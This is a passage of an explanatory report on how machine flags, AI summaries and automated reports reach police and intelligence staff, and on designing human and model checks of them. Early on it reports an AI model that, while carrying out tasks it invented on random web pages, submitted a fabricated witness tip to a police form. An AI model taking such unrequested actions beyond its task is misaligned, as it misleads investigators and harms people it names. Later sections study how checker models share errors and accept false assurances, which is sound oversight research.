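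The model was inventing example tasks and carrying them out on randomly chosen web pages. Nobody had asked it to deceive the police. Its instructions prohibited logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

The department's system marked the tip as spam, and it never reached homicide investigators. Officials did not explain why. If the spam label was based on how the form arrived, that is reassuring. If it was based on the vague wording, the system may also discard tips from frightened people who don't want to put much in writing, and investigators wouldn't see those either.

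If the tip had gone through, none of the usual checks on a summary would have helped. "A witness saw someone matching the description near the scene" would have been a faithful summary of the form. Comparing the form with the case file would have seemed to corroborate the tip, because the street would have matched, but the model had copied the street from the department's own page. An investigator would have discovered that there was no witness only by trying to contact the supposed witness.

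The police learned of the tip 81 days after the model sent it. Anthropic found it on 28 September, after 72 days, and told the department on 7 October. The police called the delay unacceptable. In a live investigation, officers could have spent those weeks looking for a person who did not exist.

### Reports that no one at the platform has read

Online platforms report suspected child sexual abuse material to the American authorities, sometimes based only on an automated flag. A federal appeals court examined one such report in United States v. Wilson in 2021. Google's software had matched four of Wilson's email attachments to images that employees had previously viewed and classified. Google reported the attachments without anyone there opening them, and the national clearing house forwarded the report without opening them either. A San Diego police officer was the first to open them, and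 then described the images in search warrant applications. The court ruled that the officer had needed a warrant to open the attachments. Other federal appeals courts had allowed similar searches.

The flag in Wilson's case was strong because people had already seen copies of the images. When a program flags a new photograph, or a language model flags a conversation, no person has already judged the same material. If the report leaves out what kind of flag it is based on, an investigator may trust a model's guess as much as a match with a known image.

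Officers' complaints about these reports, such as those in New Mexico about Meta's alerts, are often about missing evidence, so they don't show how often the automated flags are wrong. Platforms have little reason to hold weak reports back, because US law penalises them for knowingly failing to report this material but not for reporting too much.

### When people keep a flag to themselves

Holding a flag back can be far worse than forwarding a false one. On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old shot dead a teacher and five students at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, according to NPR's *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection* (2026). The attacker had used ChatGPT, and OpenAI did not alert the authorities despite internal warnings. The province is suing OpenAI in California. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*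 (2026) reports the province's allegation that the company had flagged the conversations and failed to warn the police.

Bond (2026) reports in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* that other lawsuits accuse OpenAI's global affairs team of overruling recommendations to alert the police. OpenAI denies this, and no court has ruled on it. If the plaintiffs are right, the system found the conversations and staff recognised the danger, but the company didn't warn the police, who could have visited the house. In that case, a more sensitive detector would have made no difference.

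This case is known because a shooting followed. Judging a rule for forwarding conversations to the police also requires knowing how many other users wrote equally alarming things and harmed nobody. Suppose 10 people in the imagined collection of 100,000 are planning an attack. The system from the first section would flag nine of them, along with about 1,000 people who are not planning one. If staff forwarded every flag, the police would investigate about 111 harmless people for every dangerous one. Staff who read the conversations first could rule out many of the 1,000, though some serious threats will be hard to tell from empty ones.

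West Midlands Police made both kinds of error about the same match. The force passed false claims about Maccabi's fans to the advisory group and put much less emphasis on the danger those fans faced from some local people, although it had high-confidence intelligence of local tension. The Home Affairs Committee found that the force had played this risk down. Someone who checked every claim about the fans in the police report could still have had a distorted picture of the threat.

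### Who pays for each error

A false report first harms the person it names. Daly could face a search of his home and garage, questions from his bank and an entry in police files that outlasts the investigation. He may never see the sentence that started it, and so may be unable to correct it. In Birmingham, fans who had done nothing wrong could not attend a match, and the committee found that trust in the police was seriously damaged, especially among the local Jewish community.

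False reports also take time away from people with genuine reports. If a team forwards all 1,089 flags unread, the receiving offices get 999 false leads and, at four hours each, would spend about 4,000 hours on them. Reading the flagged items first would take the team 91 hours. If this removed nine in ten of the false leads, it would save the receiving offices about 3,600 hours. But the team gets none of those hours back, so a manager who looks only at the team's workload will see 91 extra hours of work and no benefit.

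When people fail to forward a true flag, victims and their families suffer the harm. The organisation that held it back may face no consequences unless the harm occurs and someone discovers that it knew. After a lawsuit like British Columbia's, a company has a strong reason to send the police more reports, including weak ones. This reduces the company's legal risk but creates more work for the police and leads to more investigations of its users.

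The earlier rule for choosing which items to read can also be applied to forwarding flags. If missing an attacker is 1,000 times as bad as investigating a harmless person, it makes sense to forward anything with more than about a 0.1% chance of being a real threat. The flags in the attack example have a 0.9% chance, so all of them would be forwarded. But this calculation adds up harms to different people, and the 1,000 harmless users are made worse off so that others will be safer.

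The harm done by a mistaken report depends partly on its wording. If a company writes "This user is planning an attack", the police could send armed officers to the user's home. If it writes "Our software flagged these messages, and nobody here has established whether the threat is real", the police have a reason to read the messages and make enquiries first. A company that sends the second version can justify forwarding weaker flags, because its mistakes will do less harm.

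## Recording what was machine output and what was checked

An organisation can admit that nobody has checked a flag only if it records who checked what. Each office that handled the invented tip about Daly needed to know which words came from the model and whether anyone had compared them with the tip. The organisation could preserve that information by letting a machine change an item's place in the queue but requiring a person's recorded check before the item's status changes to a finding.

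Under this rule, the model can still score, sort and summarise, but a flag does not become a finding just because the score was high, a second model also flagged the item or several offices passed it on. Items that the model ranked low are unreviewed, not rejected. In the imagined collection, the 98,911 unflagged items would keep the status "unreviewed", so nobody could later cite the record as evidence that the team had cleared them.

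### A record for each statement

Software can enforce the rule if every statement has its own record. One verdict on a whole summary is too coarse, because a reviewer can approve the gist and overlook a word. This is a record for the summary that added "forged" to the tip about Daly:

| Field | Entry | Who or what enters it |
|---|---|---|
| Source passage | Tip 48213, first two sentences | Reviewer |
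| Model and version | Model M, version 4.2 | Software |
| Prompt | Tip-summary prompt 12, with its full text | Software |
| Score | 0.83 | Model |
| Summary | "Tipster's cousin thinks garage owner Daly may have supplied a forged passport last spring." | Model |
| Reviewer | J. Hale, tip-line specialist | Software, from the login |
| What the reviewer opened | The full tip, 14:02 to 14:06; no databases | Software |
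| Verdict | Summary rejected, corrected statement confirmed | Reviewer |
| Reason | The tip does not mention forgery | Reviewer |
| Confirmed statement | "A tipster says a cousin who works at Daly's garage thinks he may have got a passport for a man last spring." | Reviewer |
| Time | 12 November 2026, 14:07 | Software |

Hale has established what the tipster wrote, but hasn't established what Daly did. A finding that Daly supplied a passport would need its own record with a different source, such as an interview with the cousin. The confirmed statement therefore has to attribute the allegation to the tipster. Otherwise the next office may take "confirmed" to mean that Daly supplied the passport.

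The record has to keep the summary as well as the prompt. Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards* points out that identical inputs can produce different outputs, so running the prompt again may not bring back the sentence that Hale saw. The version number helps the team trace recurring errors. If version 4.2 often adds "forged" to tips about passports, the team can retrieve all of that version's summaries and recheck them. The saved scores and verdicts also give the team the judged examples it needs for calibration.

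### From flagged to forwarded

| Step | Who or what can take it | What the record must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Model or person | Score or category, model and version |
| Opened | Reviewer | The software's log of what the reviewer opened |
| Checked against source | Reviewer | The passage that bears on the statement |
| Confirmed or rejected | Reviewer | Verdict, reason and exact wording |
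| Forwarded | Reviewer or supervisor | The recipient, and the status of each statement |

The model's account can't write in the reviewer's fields, and the software won't accept a verdict until the reviewer has opened the source and marked a passage. Items normally go through the steps in order, but emergencies need an exception. If a tip describes an attack planned for tonight, a specialist should be able to forward it immediately. Forwarding doesn't change an item's status, so the recipient's copy should carry the label "flagged, not checked".

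The same applies when the next office rewrites the statement. "Daly is known to supply forged passports" would be a new statement and need its own check. The list of recipients lets Hale send them a correction later. The tip number exposes circular reporting, because two reports that cite tip 48213 have one source even if their wording differs.

Software fills in most of the fields. If filling in the rest takes a minute per item, the 1,089 flagged items would add about 18 hours to the 91 hours of reading. A greater weakness is that the software controls only what passes through it. A record kept in West Midlands Police's intelligence department, for example, would have missed the material that bypassed the department.

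### What a tick in a box proves

Many systems record human review only as a tick or a yes-or-no answer. The reports of child sexual abuse material that companies send to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States contain a field of this kind. According to the forensics firm Garrett Discovery, the field covers whether the company viewed the entire contents of the file. NCMEC, which runs the CyberTipline, does not verify what companies submit. Companies' reports in 2025 contained 61.8 million files, according to NCMEC.

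*Verizon and Its Cloud Vendor Must Face Lawsuit for Reporting “CSAM” That Wasn’t* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) describes the case of a man named Lawshe, who had stored legal adult pornography in Verizon's cloud service. Software matched two of his images to entries on a list of suspect files. NCMEC had tagged one entry as "apparent" abuse material and the other as "unconfirmed". Verizon's vendor, Synchronoss, reported the second image, stating that it "had viewed the entire contents" and that the image showed a young child. Police arrested Lawshe based on this report, and he later got the charges dropped.

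Lawshe alleged that nobody at Synchronoss had looked at the images, and that anyone who did would have seen adults. The parties settled in January 2026 and the court withdrew its earlier ruling, so no court has decided whether he was right. Pfefferkorn doubts that a review by the company would have helped, because the arrest is hard to explain if the people in the images were obviously adults. The police may have relied on the statement that someone had already looked.

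Software can also add the tick. Coop, a free tool that helps platforms review content and send these reports, sets the field to "true" for the files it uploads, according to its documentation, ROOST's *NCMEC CyberTipline*. A person has to submit the report, but one report can contain many files from the same user, and the documentation doesn't indicate that Coop checks whether the reviewer opened each one.

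A reviewer can truthfully tick a box marked "human reviewed" after checking very little of the machine output. In the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. Johnson* (2026), a detective received about 220 files that Google's software had flagged. He opened three or four, confirmed that they showed abuse and began drafting a warrant application. At that point, "human reviewed" would have been accurate for less than 2% of the files.

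Better evidence of a check includes the software's log of what the reviewer opened, the passage the reviewer marked, and a reason specific to that item. None of these proves that the reviewer was paying attention, but faking them all takes almost as much effort as doing the check.

A supervisor can also look for patterns across many records. In the imagined collection, where 8% of flags are true, a reviewer who confirms half of the flags they review is probably not checking them. A long run of approved summaries is another warning sign, because at a 10% error rate, 50 summaries in a row would almost certainly include a faulty one.

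### When the police need a warrant

The viewed-by-company field has legal consequences in the United States. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, but not by private companies. If someone at a company has already looked at a file, the police can usually look at it too without a warrant. Stanford found that platforms often leave the field blank, in which case neither NCMEC nor the police can open the file without a warrant.

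Courts disagree about files that nobody at the company opened but that match a file someone there had viewed before. The software makes the match by comparing hashes, which are short strings of characters calculated from a file's data and serve as its fingerprint. The circuits in this table are federal appeals courts:

| Court | Ruling | May police open a matched file without a warrant? |
|---|---|---|
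| Fifth Circuit | 2018 | Yes |
| Sixth Circuit | 2020 | Yes |
| Ninth Circuit (the Wilson case) | 2021 | No |
| Second Circuit | 2024 | No |
| Wisconsin Supreme Court | January 2026 | Yes |
| Fourth Circuit | March 2026 | No |
| Eleventh Circuit | July 2026 | Yes |
| D.C. Circuit | July 2026 | Undecided for inexact matches |

The courts that require a warrant compare an unopened file to a sealed envelope. They also hold that a company looking at one person's copy doesn't reduce another person's privacy. The Eleventh Circuit rejected both arguments in *United States v. Brillhart* (2026). In the court's view, an exact match only repeats a judgement that a person has already made about the same file, so the police learn nothing important by opening it. The court cites a judges' guide that puts the chance of two different files sharing a hash below one in a billion.

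That figure measures whether two files are the same, not whether the first person classified the file correctly, which was the problem with the "unconfirmed" image in Lawshe's case. A useful record would therefore include the original classification and the name of whoever made it. The report in Brillhart's case came closer to this than most, because it specified that Google had verified the file by hash matching. The officer who received it understood that someone had previously viewed an identical file but nobody had viewed this one.

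Google's reports on Johnson noted that no employee had viewed his files, but the software that flagged them also accepts slightly modified videos and partial matches. The D.C. Circuit knew of no court that had treated an inexact match as equivalent to a person's viewing, and it did not decide the question. It upheld the conviction because a magistrate judge had told the police they could open the files. Before the judge did so, a prosecutor had made the detective rewrite his application without anything he had learned from the files he opened early. The detective could do this only because he knew which facts had come from those files.

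This field comes closer to the status rule than any other existing standard. It separates machine output from human review for each file, and in half the circuits that have ruled on exact matches, police need a warrant if the answer is "no". But the field has no place for a name, a time or a reason, and a "no" doesn't distinguish an exact match from a program's guess.

The field may also lose its legal importance. A petition to the US Supreme Court, *Blocker v. United States* (2026), concerns whether users, by accepting a provider's terms of service, allow the police to search their files without a warrant. If so, whether anyone at the company had looked at the files would no longer matter in such cases, and companies would have less reason to fill in the field carefully.

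### Rules for intelligence reports

Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2015), requires American intelligence analysts to describe the quality of their sources and methods, explain their uncertainty, and distinguish the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgements. A companion directive, *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, covers how reports identify their sources so that readers can find and retrieve them.

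Directive 203 also assigns a range of probabilities to each expression of likelihood, such as 55% to 80% for "likely" and 5% to 20% for "very unlikely". A flagged item in the imagined collection has an 8% chance of being relevant. An analyst who followed the directive would have to call its relevance "very unlikely", which few readers would guess from the word "flagged".

The directive would have prevented some of the changes to the Daly tip, such as the loss of "may", but it would not reliably have caught "forged". It has categories only for source information and analysts' judgements and does not mention AI, so a model's summary fits neither category. An analyst who files the summary as source information records the model's mistake as evidence. The directive also covers analytic reports but not the queue that feeds them, and it exempts purely law-enforcement information, which would exclude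 most police tips.

In June 2026 the CIA's journal published proposals to close part of this gap. Analysts would have to mark AI contributions and describe the prompts behind them, and agencies would keep audit logs to trace how AI contributed to mistaken assessments. These are the author's views, not agency policy. Labeling the sentence as AI output would have kept readers from mistaking "forged" for the tipster's word. But a label doesn't show whether anyone checked the sentence, and an audit log that people read only after a failure doesn't stop an unchecked flag from going out.

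The same article partly undermines its own proposal by arguing that AI influences how analysts frame a problem before they write anything, so it may be impossible to say which parts of a finished judgement came from the model. The status rule avoids this difficulty because it doesn't depend on where an idea came from. If an analyst adopts a model's suggestion and then finds support for it in the source, it counts as a finding.

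Senior readers may not want all this detail. Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, studied the question for Britain's Joint Intelligence Organisation and the intelligence agency GCHQ, using interviews, focus groups and an exercise with senior officials. They recommend guidance on when a report should mention AI, with technical details available on request. That could be compatible with the rule if the full record exists and the minister sees only one line of it, such as "checked against the original by a named analyst".

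Officials in the study were more willing to trust AI-derived insights when other kinds of sources supported them, which is sensible unless the support is circular reporting. Hughes and colleagues also conclude that whoever produces an assessment remains responsible for accounting for the limits of the AI behind it. This is hard for an analyst to do if the summary isn't labeled as machine output.

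### Oversight under the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output and override it. The article doesn't require anyone to open the source before acting on an output. A police force could give its staff a good screen, training and an override button, and they could still approve every flag without reading the source.

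Article 14 is much stricter about systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other physical features. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, and the system's logs must identify those people. This closely resembles the status rule. However, governments can waive the two-person check for policing, migration, border control and asylum if the law treats it as disproportionate, and these are the areas where a false match does the most harm.

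The act excludes systems used only for national security. It also exempts some systems that do narrow or preparatory work, unless they profile people. The supplier of a tool that only summarises tips might claim that exemption, much as DHS classed ICE's tip tool as "not high-impact".

The oversight requirements for police systems do not yet apply. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment delaying them came into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for the uses that the act lists as high-risk. Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms that these include law enforcement.

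### Should a flag justify a police stop?

If only a person's check can produce a finding, it is unclear what the police may do with an unchecked flag. Laperruque (2026), in *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions*, argues that a flag should not replace the evidence police need before they use their powers. The US Border Patrol, for instance, has software that scans licence-plate camera records and flags cars for stops because of their driving patterns. In Oregon, an ICE officer testified that a raid followed a lead from a Palantir tool called ELITE, and that he did not know what data the lead came from.

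Laperruque also quotes Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee. According to Thompson, ICE officials said that officers may ignore a birth certificate if the facial-recognition app Mobile Fortify identifies someone as a foreigner. If so, ICE has reversed the status rule by letting a machine's output override evidence that a person can check.

Police have always worked from leads that prove nothing by themselves, such as anonymous calls and burglar alarms. Machine flags can also be better evidence than many human tips. Lexipol, a police training company, advises that a hash match with known abuse material can strongly support a search warrant, but recommends getting the warrant before anyone opens the file. One federal appeals court has held that officers didn't need to view the matched files before applying for a warrant. It reasoned that requiring them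 to do so would demand near-certainty, when the law requires only a fair probability.

A lead traditionally gives the police a reason to investigate, but not necessarily a reason to stop someone. In Florida v. J.L. (2000), the US Supreme Court held that an anonymous tip about a young man with a gun did not by itself justify stopping and frisking him. The police needed some sign that the tip was reliable. If a machine flag is a lead like any other, the police should also need some sign that it is reliable before they stop someone because of it.

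An exact hash match would pass, because a person has already judged the same file and the comparison almost never fails. A "suspicious" driving pattern would not, because it depends on a statistical guess about what smugglers do, and plenty of people on long road trips drive the same way. At the imagined collection's precision of 8%, police who stopped every flagged driver would stop about eleven innocent people for each offender. The stop itself would harm those people, even if the officer cleared them within minutes.

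The Border Patrol's own precision could be much better or worse than 8%. To find out, the agency would have to record every stop that began with a flag, including those where officers found nothing. In several stops that Laperruque describes, the software's role came out only when drivers asked questions or a case reached court. If officers write down a traffic violation as the reason for a stop and leave out the flag, neither a judge nor the agency can work out how often the flags are right.

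## Making the human check independent

Suppose an analyst reads "Daly supplies forged passports", notes the score of 0.93 and then opens the tip. The analyst is now looking for signs of forgery, and the phrase "may have got a passport" looks like one. A colleague who opened the tip without seeing the summary would have to work out what it alleges. Both might record "confirmed", but the colleague's verdict is better evidence because the analyst is likely to repeat the model's mistakes.

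How much this matters depends on how far the two sets of mistakes overlap. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two judges accept the same false claim:

both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each judge accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they err independently. The paper applies the formula to pairs of models, but it works equally well for a model and a person. Suppose the model accepts 10% of false claims and the reviewer accepts 5%:

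| Correlation between errors | False claims that both accept | Share of the model's errors that the reviewer misses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 5% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 25% |
| 0.69, the highest possible here | 5% | 50% |

The reviewer is equally accurate in all three rows, but misses ten times as many of the model's errors in the last row as in the first. A reviewer's overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide to their value as a check, which depends on how often they are right about the items the model got wrong.

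### Source before summary

The simplest remedy is to show reviewers the source first. In the shopping experiment by Wang and colleagues, a negative AI summary influenced people much less if they had already read the customer reviews.

Reviewers who read the source before the summary lose most of the time the summary would save. That hardly matters for a four-sentence tip, but it defeats the purpose of summarising a 300-page case file. For long files, the software could show the passages behind each claim in the summary, ask the reviewer what those passages establish, and only then show the claim. This check is less independent than reading the whole file, because the model has chosen the passages.

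### A judgement recorded before the machine's

The summary still affected ratings somewhat when people saw it last, so reviewers should also record a judgement before seeing it. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which means designing a task so that people have to think before they can continue. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where a doctor may have to name an alternative diagnosis before accepting the obvious one.

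Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that people relied less on wrong AI advice when the system used cognitive forcing to make them think first, for example by asking for their own decision before showing the AI's. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues report in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) that people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome.

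*Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) summarises older research which found that explanations can increase overreliance on AI, although designers had hoped they would be enough to help people spot bad advice. Explanations reduce overreliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. A reviewer can check "Flagged because line 2 mentions a passport" by looking at line 2, but "Flagged because the text suggests organised document fraud" gives them no specific line to check.

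Ghosh and colleagues tested cognitive forcing with a language model in 2026. The model wrote a plan and a draft for writing tasks, such as one based on a set of product reviews, and 214 participants judged whether the draft was ready to use. Before judging, one group identified the assumptions behind the plan, a second said how the result would change if a key step were different, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Identifying assumptions reduced overreliance the most and did not increase mental effort. Doing both exercises brought no further benefit, so adding prompts may only annoy people. Participants thought the "what if" exercise was more helpful than identifying assumptions, which is another reason not to choose a review procedure based on staff preference.

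The participants could see the AI's plan while they answered, so this experiment tested whether people can question machine output, not whether they can judge independently of it. A tip-line version might use the question "What would have to be true for this summary to be right?" For "forged" to be right, the cousin would have to have known the passport was a fake, and that isn't in the tip.

Reviewers also need a way to record that they can't tell. In two studies reported in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants without AI advice declined to answer 36% and 44% of the time. When participants could ask an AI, they almost never declined, though they were still free to. "Can't tell" is often the right answer for an anonymous tip, and reviewers may be more willing to choose it before the machine's answer is available.

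### Looking for the truth after seeing the answer

Recording a judgement first doesn't stop people from abandoning it later. The pathologists studied by Rosbach and colleagues had made their own estimates two weeks earlier but still gave the AI's estimates nearly half the weight.

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two studies of this problem with language models. In the first, 192 people each answered four difficult two-choice questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They recorded their own answer, questioned a chatbot that was right about three of the four, and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but copying the chatbot every time would have scored 75%.

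Half of the participants also read the model's arguments for both possible answers before the conversation. Their overall accuracy was not reliably better, but they did better on the questions that the chatbot got wrong, which are the errors a human check is meant to catch. A team could similarly ask the model for the best case that a flag is true and the best case that it is false.

In the second study, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, they gave an initial estimate, read GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate. After the research they were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. This also happened in a later group who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suspect that participants grew more confident whenever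 they found support for any part of the answer. Similarly, someone who confirms that Daly owns a garage on Mill Road could become more confident that he forges passports.

Final accuracy was 74%, and it was 73% for participants who also received research guidelines written by GPT-4. Experts judged that only about 40% of the questions in those guidelines were likely to help. Ten other people who did the same task with web searches and no AI also averaged 73%. Two of them beat all 106 people in the main study, and two others scored below 60%. A group of ten is too small to support much of a conclusion, but access to AI answers that were right three-quarters of the time brought no visible gain.

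The system has to keep the reviewer's first judgement because that is the independent one. Suppose Hale, the specialist in the earlier example, writes "second-hand, one passport, nothing about forgery" before seeing the summary, then approves a summary that includes "forged". A colleague can spot the conflict only if the software saves both entries instead of overwriting the first with the final verdict. Writing the first note might take a minute per item.

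### Hidden scores and shuffled order

A reviewer who can't see the summary may still see an item's score or know that it came near the top of the list. The software can hide both until the reviewer has recorded a verdict. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which displaying a model's confidence helped people estimating house prices decide when to trust the model. That supports showing scores to someone who wants to combine the model's score with their own judgment, but a checker should give a separate opinion before seeing the score.

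Hiding the score achieves little if the queue contains only flagged items, because the reviewer knows the model chose every one. Recchia and colleagues warn that merely guessing the model's answer can bias evaluators. Mixing in unflagged items makes guessing harder. Adding one for every ten flagged items would take about 18 hours of review at ten minutes per item, but a reviewer who knows the ratio can still assume that most items are flagged. An even mix would hide the model's choice completely but double the work.

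Shuffling the queue keeps reviewers from expecting less as they go down the list, but it could also put a tip about an attack planned for tonight in 900th place. A team could pull out the urgent items first and shuffle the rest within each day's batch. The evidence for hiding and shuffling comes mostly from experiments on order and anchoring, not from direct tests with analysts, so a team should try both on a small batch before adopting them.

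### Two blinded reviewers

Two people can check the same item, but neither should see the model's verdict or the other's, because seeing one would anchor their own. If each misses 20% of faulty summaries and their errors are independent, both will miss only 4%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, which is plausible because some faults are hard for anyone to spot, both will miss about 9%.

Two reviewers may disagree more often than a manager expects. Eicher and da Silva (2026), in *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback*, reviewed research on software that analyses students' comments about teaching. Two people judged whether the same 51 studies belonged in the review. They agreed on only 36, which is barely better than chance (Cohen's kappa = 0.11). Many of these studies had gone to a person because the models gave conflicting results, so they may have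 been harder to judge than average.

At that rate, about 320 of the 1,089 flags in the imagined collection would need a third reader. Two reviewers at ten minutes per item would take 363 hours, and the third would add 53. So much disagreement often means that the criteria are vague. For example, one reviewer may count second-hand rumours as relevant while the other doesn't. By trying the procedure on 50 items first, the team would find such problems before reviewing the rest.

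### Known cases planted in the queue

All these arrangements can fail if reviewers click through without reading. A supervisor can measure reviewers' attention by planting items with known answers in the queue. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend running studies with planted errors and logging whether people open the sources.

For example, a supervisor could take an old tip with a correct summary and, in the summary, change "last spring" to "this spring" or delete the mention of the cousin. Reviewing fifty such cases would take about eight hours. If reviewers caught 40 of them, their true catch rate for errors of that kind would probably be between 67% and 89%. If they caught 80% of real errors, and 10% of summaries had one, they would miss about 22 of the 109 faulty summaries among the flags.

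The supervisor also has to plant summaries known to be correct, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch all 50 errors. The measured detection rate covers only the kinds of error planted, and a wrong date is easier to notice than an omitted caveat. Reviewers who recognise the planted cases may check them more carefully than real ones. The software must remove planted cases before anyone forwards them, or an invented allegation about a real garage could reach the police.

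### Links from claims to passages

A link from each claim to its source makes checking quicker. Xu, Liu and colleagues built a tool that adds these links to summaries of many documents (*Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification*, 2026). The US Department of Defense helped fund it, and two of the researchers work there. Like the faithfulness checks described earlier, the tool splits a summary into claims, and a model labels each one as supported, contradicted or lacking evidence. To find the evidence, the tool compares each claim with every sentence in the sources and keeps the sentences that have a similar meaning or enough words in common. It displays the documents as cards, highlights the relevant sentences and draws lines from the summary to the documents.

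In one demonstration, a summary said that Hurricane Harvey reached Texas as a Category 5 storm. The tool linked the claim to an article that said Category 4 and marked the claim as contradicted.

The researchers tested the tool, published in July 2026, with 18 people and three collections of 60 news articles. Each participant did ten tasks with each of three layouts:

| How the screen arranged the articles | Correct answers, of 10 | Minutes | Confidence, of 7 |
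|---|---|---|---|
| In a list | 6.33 | 12.25 | 5.64 |
| By topic | 8.61 | 10.68 | 6.24 |
| By the part of the summary they relate to | 8.61 | 8.24 | 6.31 |

All three layouts had the same links and labels, so the experiment measured only the effect of their arrangement. Most of the improvement came from questions about which topics and documents mattered. The layouts made little difference when participants looked for contradicted claims, and no detectable difference when they looked for claims without evidence. When participants had to pick the documents behind a sentence, the layout based on the summary made them more confident but no more accurate.

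The screen also displayed the model's label for each claim, so participants could find the contradicted claim by looking for its label. The study therefore doesn't show whether they would have noticed a wrong label, which a reviewer has to do when the tool makes a mistake.

A link to the source helps only if a reviewer opens it and checks that the passage supports the claim. A summary could say "Daly supplied a forged passport" and link to "may have got a passport for a man last spring". That is the right passage, but it doesn't say the passport was forged, and it says only that Daly may have got it. If reviewers open 30% of links and spot 80% of the errors behind them, they catch 24% of all errors. Spotting every error behind those links would raise that only to 30%, so a team should first get reviewers to open more links.

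Links also start from statements in the summary, so they can't lead to something it omitted. Grouping documents by topic helps reveal large omissions. In another demonstration, 26 of 60 articles formed a science group that was almost entirely missing from the summary. Grouping would not reveal the omission of the single tip about passports in a bus-station locker, because one tip would not form a group.

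### A second model that trusts the first

A second model can compare all 1,089 summaries with their sources in far less time than a person. How well it checks them depends partly on the information it is given. Liu and Gao tested this in October 2026 by having models look for security flaws in computer code, using notes from an analysis program. In some notes, a missing safety check was listed as present (a false assurance) or an existing one was listed as missing (a false alarm). The study covered 11 model configurations from four companies and 16,572 audits.

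The models found up to 19 percentage points fewer of the real flaws when given false assurances than when given true notes about the same operations. False alarms never significantly lowered accuracy and sometimes raised it, because the models looked for the supposedly missing check and found it. One DeepSeek model disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances.

The same model could detect most of the false assurances when it tried. Asked only to check the claims, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. The researchers suggest that an assurance gives a model a reason to stop looking. They tried several remedies on this model:

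| Remedy | Change in accuracy under false assurances |
|---|---|
| Present assurances as claims to verify | +18 points at first, +8 on new code, which could be chance |
| Print the source line beside each note | No improvement |
| Make the model judge the code before it sees the notes | +5 points, which could be chance |
| Check each claim in a separate call, then show which ones failed | +12 points on new code |

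Printing the source line did not help even when the line contradicted the note, so a model, too, can fail to use evidence it is given. Asking the model to commit to a judgement first, as cognitive forcing does with people, did little against false assurances. The separate check worked best, but a Qwen model gained only 6 points from it, which could be due to chance.

In triage, "this summary has passed verification" and "the tip does not mention a weapon" are both assurances, so a checking model should receive the source and one claim at a time, without the first model's verdict. Code is convenient for testing a checker because a safety check is either present or absent. The checker may do worse with a tipster's vague remarks.

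### When two models share a mistake

Hiding the first model's verdict does not make a second model independent, because both may find the same items difficult. In Eicher and da Silva's review, two models from different companies judged 53 studies without seeing each other's answers and agreed on 51. Of the 38 studies a human reviewer had marked as relevant, one model wrongly rejected four, and the other rejected the same four and one more. If their errors had been independent, the two models would have wrongly rejected only about half a study in common, on average.

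Whenever both models accepted a study, the human reviewer agreed, so the models' agreement was good evidence for keeping a study. It was much weaker evidence for rejecting one. If people had read only the cases where the models disagreed, they would have missed the four studies that both models rejected but the reviewer accepted. One person set the standard in this test, so some of the models' "errors" may be debatable.

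Larger comparisons also find that models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlapped more between models that were individually accurate, came from the same developer or shared a base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as their capabilities improve. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), even two different kinds of machine judge made errors on the same cases, so passing cases from one to the other had little benefit.

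Gorbett and colleagues found that pairing models from different families did little to stop them from accepting the same false claims. They tested 15 open models on claims known to be true or false. Pairing models this way lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second method of measurement, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Both methods read signals inside the models instead of their written answers. When the researchers used written answers, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false.

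The formula explains why diversity helped so little. Correlation accounted for only about half of the shared errors, and the rest came from each model's own error rate. A team may therefore gain more from a more accurate checker than from one made by a different company. Adding many checkers is also inefficient. Gorbett and colleagues cite a finding that nine leading models together provided about as much information as two independent votes.

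The paper also describes a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. A team gives both models a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. In the paper's example, two models accept the same false statement in 10 of 100 pairs, and in 6 of those they also accept the true one. The test finds those 6, but the other 4 look like correct answers. A low count therefore doesn't prove that shared errors are rare, especially with models that seldom contradict themselves.

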